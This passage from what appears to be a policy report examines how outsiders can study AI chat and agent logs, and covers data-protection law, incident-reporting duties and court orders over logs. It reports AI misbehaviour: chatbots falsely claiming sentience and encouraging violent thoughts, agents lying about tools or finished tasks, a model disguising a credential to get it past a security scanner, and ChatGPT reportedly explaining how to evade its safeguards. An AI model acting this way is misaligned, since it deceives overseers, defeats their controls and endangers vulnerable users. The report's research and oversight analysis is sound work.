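Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate validation on five OpenAI models and 19 categories of bad behaviour. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written the prompts years before the model existed. The two studies share three models and some researchers, so the second is a useful extension of the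 first but not an independent replication.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they can't read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own graders can see but the company doesn't publish. If a model writes in its reasoning that it is guessing, then tells the user that a museum opens at nine, an outsider sees only a confident answer. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the reasoning was unavailable.

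The average loss across all kinds of misalignment was much smaller. The error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in the five-model study and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the three-model study, where the difference could have been due to chance. Missing reasoning therefore seems to be a smaller problem for outsiders than old conversations, except when the failure is the model saying something it doesn't believe.

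### Where WildChat fails

WildChat did worst on the six kinds of misalignment most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. The result still makes sense, because about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, so nobody has tested WildChat against the traffic of a full coding agent like Codex.

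WildChat's users were unusual too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that WildChat had too many heavy users and many automated requests built from templates. Over the six-month study, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. Some of this gap must be due to Copilot's place inside a search engine, where people go to look things up, so ChatGPT's users may be more like WildChat's than Copilot's are.

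Hicke, a Cornell researcher, did this work as an intern at Microsoft. Internships give academics another way to access private traffic, but Microsoft couldn't release the conversations for anyone else to check.

WildChat also shows little about how people change over months. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, and 837 of more than 2.6 million had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. Chat histories that people obtained under European data protection law had nearly twice as many turns per conversation as those of WildChat's heavy users.

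### Conversations that users donate

Donors can provide whole histories, including conversations they had before they knew a researcher would read them. This makes donations especially useful for studying harm that develops slowly.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, a total of 391,562 messages. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through a support group or journalists. A language model labelled the messages, and people checked a sample of 560, with moderate agreement. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. The chatbots wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. After users expressed suicidal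 thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases.

The donated histories show how conversations with users in distress unfold, which OpenAI's weekly percentages couldn't. But they can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and excluded histories without signs of delusion. To establish whether the chatbots caused the delusions, researchers would also need histories from similar people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well.

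Donated conversations can also be used to test new models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the replies tested for it. When answering the same messages, GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% of replies and GPT-4o, which had written most of the original ones, did so in 50.3%. The drop from 86.2% to 15.6% therefore probably overstates the improvement between models.

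The researchers had picked excerpts where the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better even from the same model. The replays also lacked ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress. Longer histories made the results worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The team didn't release these longer histories because it couldn't reliably de-identify them, so other researchers can't repeat the part of the test that most resembles a long delusional conversation.

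Some researchers pay for donations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that a data company had paid people to share. Payment can bring in people who have no complaint about a chatbot, but it probably attracts those who need the money or have little to hide. Other datasets collect conversations that users have made public through a "share" link. *ShareChat* (2025) points out that people probably share the chats they consider suitable or valuable. More than 70% of its conversations came from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

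Donated chat histories also contain other people's private information. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful conversations, including borderline ones, through secure repositories. These records would include people who would never answer a survey, though the company would still decide which conversations counted as harmful.

### Coding agents that work in public

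Software developers leave unusually detailed records because many of them work in public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 agent sessions, dating from May 2025 to September 2026, from 40,565 popular GitHub projects. The records include prompts, written reasoning, commands and their results. They also include failed sessions, which developers might leave out if they chose what to donate.

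The team didn't ask developers for permission, because the sessions were already public on GitHub. Developers who knew that visitors to their project could read a session may still not have expected it to be added to a permanent collection.

This is a far better source than WildChat for studying agents, but it covers a narrow kind of work. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent, which runs in a fresh, isolated environment each time. Sessions like the payroll developer's, in private code connected to a live database, would never appear, even though those are where an agent could do the most damage.

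Smaller collections include sessions with agents that run on developers' own computers. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to share them, and it warns that these developers are early adopters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, combining part of that collection with logs that other developers had left in public projects. Microsoft has analysed 13.5 million private Copilot conversations, but according to Richards and colleagues it published only aggregate figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the public sessions resemble those private conversations.

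### Records that criminals left exposed

Coding agents also leave logs on the user's own machine. In 2026, researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes what the logs contained.

One man used an AI to build a system that emailed tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. When the AI objected, he said the recipients were former members of his own website, and the AI accepted this. Talos didn't believe him, because the lists had names such as "bigbasket", an unrelated business, and old complaints showed that the website had taken contacts from people's address books without permission. A provider that read only the conversation might have believed him too. The logs also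 had gaps. For example, they show that the AI wrote a later set of marketing emails but not whether anyone sent them.

Files on a criminal's computer can reveal things that no single provider sees. Cisco Talos watched one person give up on a restricted model and finish the task with an uncensored one. The first model's provider would have known only that the person had stopped asking. In another case, Talos found no conversations but recovered a hacker's instructions to the AI and the resulting tools and output. The hacker had scanned 9,180 computers and taken passwords or code from 54 of them, according to Axios.

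These cases are detailed, recent and unguarded, since the people involved didn't expect anyone else to read their logs. But people who leave their logs open on the internet are presumably more careless than the average criminal, and perhaps less skilled. Some of the people Talos studied also seemed to be legitimate security researchers. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI misuse there is or what share of it succeeds. They may also contain victims' passwords and personal details, so Talos can't simply publish them for others to check.

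### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should build decoys that trap hackers' AI agents. A company might set up a fake payroll database of invented employees. No honest employee has a reason to open it, so nearly every visit is worth investigating, and an intruder would see no real salary data.

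The decoy would record commands and their timing, but not the prompts behind them. If a visitor sent several well-chosen commands a second and adapted each one to the last result, the company could reasonably suspect an AI agent. It usually couldn't tell which model was responsible or what the model's user had asked for. Skilled attackers may also recognise decoys. And decoys can't detect fraudulent letters, fake romances or other misuse that doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

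### The sources compared

| Source | Freshness | Representativeness | Can outsiders check it? | Privacy risk | Ability to reveal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's summaries, as in the pilot | Months old | Good for consumer plans; no business customers | Only the clusters and counts | Low | Broad types, but few details of how users evade safeguards |
| WildChat | Mostly 2023–2024 in OpenAI's tests | Poor for current use, very poor for agents | Yes, every conversation | Moderate | Weak, since users knew that researchers would publish their chats |
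| Donated histories | Can be recent | Depends on recruitment | Usually only the research team | High | Good for harm to donors, poor for crime |
| Public coding-agent sessions | Up to September 2026 | Good for public projects on one platform | Yes, every session | Moderate | Weak for crime, good for agents' failures |
| Criminals' exposed logs | 2026 | Careless criminals only | Rarely | High | Very detailed, but without rates |
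| Decoy servers | Immediate | Attackers who take the bait | By the operator | Very low | Good for intrusions only |

A researcher who wants to know how often ordinary chats go wrong could start with WildChat and ask a provider to confirm the most surprising results. Exposed logs and decoys can show how misuse works, but only a provider can estimate how common it is on its own service.

### Checking public agent sessions against private ones

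No public collection of agent sessions has yet been shown to match real use. A provider could run the first check without releasing private data by applying the same graders to the public GitHub sessions and its own customers' sessions, then publishing the rate of each kind of failure in both sets.

A large gap between public and private failure rates would be acceptable if it stayed about the same from one model to the next. If agents deleted files without permission three times as often in private work as in public projects, for example, outsiders could multiply the public rate by three. But if the ratio was three for one model, one for the next and ten for the one after that, outsiders couldn't use public sessions to estimate the private rate. The provider would therefore need to repeat the comparison over several releases, and separately for businesses and individuals.

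The public collections are probably large enough to study some serious failures. OpenAI's replays with GPT-6 Astra produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks. At that rate, a collection of 20,574 sessions would contain about 13 such cases, enough to detect only a large change between models. The 635,886 GitHub sessions would contain about 400.

A harder test would be to forecast an unreleased agent's failures. Companies and individual developers would donate sessions from private projects, with a copy of the code and made-up data in place of bank details. An outside group would replay the sessions with the new model and register its forecasts, and the provider would measure the real rates after release. The forecasts should have to be more accurate than assuming the new agent will fail just as often as the old one, because OpenAI's own chat forecasts for GPT-5.4 weren't clearly more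 accurate than that.

If the outside forecasts passed their tests at several companies, outsiders could monitor agents' ordinary failures without seeing private logs. If the forecasts failed mainly on private business work, researchers would know which sessions to request from businesses and providers. Passing wouldn't show that outsiders could monitor misuse, because fraudsters are unlikely to donate the relevant sessions.

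## What the law requires providers to keep, disclose and delete

Outsiders' access to conversations depends mostly on what providers and users choose to share, but a judge or regulator can override that choice. The law also limits what providers may do with their own logs. European data protection law favours keeping little data and using it for limited purposes. Newer AI laws require the largest developers to report serious incidents, but none currently requires a provider to read its users' conversations.

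### Searching support chats for failures

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. Suppose a broadband company in Lyon runs a support chatbot, and a customer complains that it promised her a refund the company doesn't offer. The company wants to search its 40,000 chats from the past six months for other false promises.

It collected those chats to solve customers' problems, not to study the chatbot. Unless customers consent, the company can normally reuse the chats only for a purpose compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected, what customers would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect customers and what safeguards the company uses. Checking whether the bot gives customers accurate answers should qualify fairly easily, but selling the chats to a firm that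 wants to train a sales bot should not qualify. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes if the safeguards are adequate.

The company also needs a legal basis for using the chats. Asking 40,000 people for consent would be slow, and the customers whom the bot misled might be the least likely to reply. The company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that it has a genuine interest in finding the errors, that it needs the chats to do so, and that the customers' interests and rights don't outweigh its own. Customers can object to this use.

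Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. If the bot invents refunds in 1% of billing chats, a sample of 2,000 chats would contain about 20 cases, so the company would struggle to justify reading all 40,000. It should also remove names and account numbers before reading the sample and delete its working copies afterwards. But the rule sets no fixed limit, so a dangerous failure that occurs once in 100,000 chats could justify a much larger search.

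The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data. One customer mentions that she needs her connection for a home dialysis machine, which is information about her health. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, along with data on matters such as religion and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. The broadband company could use software to remove chats about health, but the software would have to process those chats to find them.

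According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), EU amendments that took effect in July extend the permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI models and systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and the company must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. The broadband company might be able to use this permission to check whether its bot treats disabled customers worse, but not to look for invented refunds.

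If the chatbot runs on an outside provider's model, the provider normally processes the chats on the broadband company's instructions. If the provider searches the chats to improve its own model, it is pursuing its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis.

Suppose the company finds that the bot invented a refund in 1% of billing chats. It can publish that figure and keep it forever, because the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous information. A detailed summary might fail the regulators' tests of anonymity. All the earlier rules still apply to the analysis behind the figure, because it used personal data. Similarly, the GDPR applies to the model's processing of conversations in Clio, even though the published clusters may fall outside it.

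### Duties to watch for incidents

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The National Law Review notes that the July amendments delayed many other duties but left those on the largest models unchanged.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents |
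| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Monitoring after release, with logging as one suggested method |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs of events, normally kept for at least six months |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Reports of "critical safety incidents" |

The high-risk rules come closest to a general duty to keep logs. They will cover uses such as screening job applicants, but probably not an agent that only corrects payslips. Where the rules apply, the logs must record events that help to identify risks, but not necessarily full transcripts.

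The code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the rules for the most advanced models. Signatories must consider a list of monitoring methods but don't have to use them all. The list includes user feedback, rewards for finding bugs, and watching public forums for patterns of use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code. A company could use these three methods without reading private conversations.

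The code also sets deadlines for incident reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include an analysis of the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them.

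That analysis may be impossible if the conversation no longer exists. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's medical advice on 1 March and dies, and his family contacts the provider on 20 April. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days will no longer have the conversation. The code lets companies state that they lack some information, so deletion isn't automatically a breach. But it also says that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of an incident, and that signatories should track relevant information beforehand. They must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this requirement doesn't cover all users' chats.

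California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and was due to take effect in January 2027.

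California's narrow definition covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The 2025 spying campaign that used Claude Code probably wouldn't have qualified, although a signatory to the EU code might have had to report it within five days.

California's reporting duty also covers some incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, might qualify if its deception met that condition. Staff would need to study the model's actions closely, but those actions took place inside the company, so reporting them wouldn't require reading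 customers' chats.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. It later sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the chatbot used its journalism. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025.

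In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, so OpenAI had to keep copies of conversations that users could no longer see. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

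In the next dispute, over disclosure, Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order limiting use of the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's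 *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then complied.

The protective order matters because de-identification is unlikely to work perfectly on 20 million conversations. If one in 10,000 still contained enough detail to identify its writer, the lawyers and experts with access could identify the writers of 2,000 conversations. The court accepted that risk under controlled conditions, without finding that the conversations were anonymous in the GDPR's sense.

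In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations have also asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

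OpenAI says that the judge and the newspaper both pointed to the willingness of another provider, Anthropic, to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit.

The people in these logs were not parties to the dispute, and it made little difference whether OpenAI had kept their chats for safety or for some other reason. A short retention period protects users because nobody can obtain a deleted conversation, but a judge can suspend deletion. If a provider that normally deletes conversations after 30 days receives a preservation order, it will hold about 13 months of them a year later.

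Moving the records to a customer's storage changes who receives a demand for them. A litigant could ask the payroll firm for its developer's sessions instead of asking Anthropic. The firm would at least know about the demand and could object, unlike most of the people whose chats were in the New York sample.

### Child abuse material and threats of violence

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and to preserve what they report for a year. OpenAI cites this reporting duty as its reason for keeping flagged images for manual review, even for customers with zero retention.

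The law doesn't require services to search for this material, so the usefulness of the duty to report depends on whether providers choose to look. A provider that scans every image will have more to report than one that scans none, and both can be complying with the law.

The US has no equally general duty to report threats of violence. Federal law allows, but does not require, online services to give users' messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

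On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations and banned the account in June 2025, but it didn't tell the police because it judged that the conversations showed no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

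After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said it would refer cases to the police more readily, even if a user hadn't named a target, a method and a time. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California over its failure to warn police. The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

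That month, a US journalist published some of the shooter's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If so, the case involved a failure by the model as well as misuse by the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

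The Tumbler Ridge case is weak evidence for keeping more conversations, because OpenAI had found the account and had enough information to ban it. The failure, if there was one, was in deciding whether to call the police.

Lowering the threshold for that call would mean reporting more harmless people to the police. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models each week. Suppose one in 100,000 writes something that resembles a threat, and one in 1,000 of those people would really attack someone. Referring them all would send police 10,000 names a week, including 10 people who would carry out an attack. The other 9,990 would include novelists, angry teenagers and people describing violence done to them. A higher threshold would avoid reporting most of these harmless people, but it would also miss some of the 10 attackers.

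### Do researchers have a right to the data?

The DSA comes closest to such a right. Its Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service under these rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

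It is unclear whether the right covers ordinary chats. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counted it as a search engine partly because it can search the web in response to a prompt. Many chats involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one.

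Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to study how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention self-harm. The DSA's list includes both risks to minors and risks to mental well-being. The psychologist must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application can go to the Dutch regulator, but the Irish one would decide, because OpenAI's European company is based in Ireland. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the decision should take at most 80 working days, or about four months, although the regulator can extend this.

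The psychologist must also specify the data in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that this may be difficult because outsiders don't know exactly what a company holds. OpenAI will have to publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers can request data that isn't in it. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment that no data leaves.

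The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets the procedure, removes one obstacle that the broadband company faced. An approved request gives the provider a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data, including sensitive data. The researchers still need their own legal basis. The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' engagement histories and records of content moderation. Chatbot conversations aren't among the examples, but under the regulation these are expected to change over time.

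OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend the request. Commercial secrecy would justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. OpenAI would have a stronger objection if the data didn't exist or if it couldn't read them because they were encrypted. So if a provider protects users' privacy by encrypting their chats in a way that it can't read, researchers can't study those chats either.

The rules for publicly accessible data are less demanding, and researchers outside universities can request it too, but few chatbot conversations are public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

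Article 40 covers only designated services, so it also wouldn't help someone studying the payroll session. A researcher studying calculator hacking in ChatGPT would have to connect it to a listed risk, perhaps to consumer protection. Outsiders still need the provider's consent to study most of the failures and misuse that providers find in business traffic.

### What remains undecided

The Commission or the courts will have to decide whether Article 40 covers chats that involve no web search. The first application for such chats could provide an answer, though not before 2027. It is also unsettled whether the DSA requires chatbot providers to alert the authorities to threats of violence. That duty applies to services that store content at users' request, which may or may not include chatbots that save a user's conversation history.

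European and American law may also conflict over deletion. The GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their data in many circumstances, while a US judge can order the company to preserve the same data. The GDPR has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but it also restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign court orders. It is unclear how far a company can rely on the exception when a preservation order covers millions of people unconnected to the lawsuit.

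Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. If a victim's lawyers could use a report against the company that filed it, companies would have a reason to describe incidents as narrowly as possible.

British Columbia's lawsuit may help decide whether a provider that sees a threat has to warn anyone. California's courts have held since 1976 that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. A chatbot company has no comparable professional relationship with its users, and it may not know who the potential victim is. But OpenAI had examined the shooter's conversations closely enough to ban the account. If the court makes liability depend on what a company knew, a provider that monitors its traffic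 could face more lawsuits than one that never looks. A duty to monitor with reasonable care would remove the advantage of not looking, but judges would have to decide how much monitoring of private conversations is reasonable.
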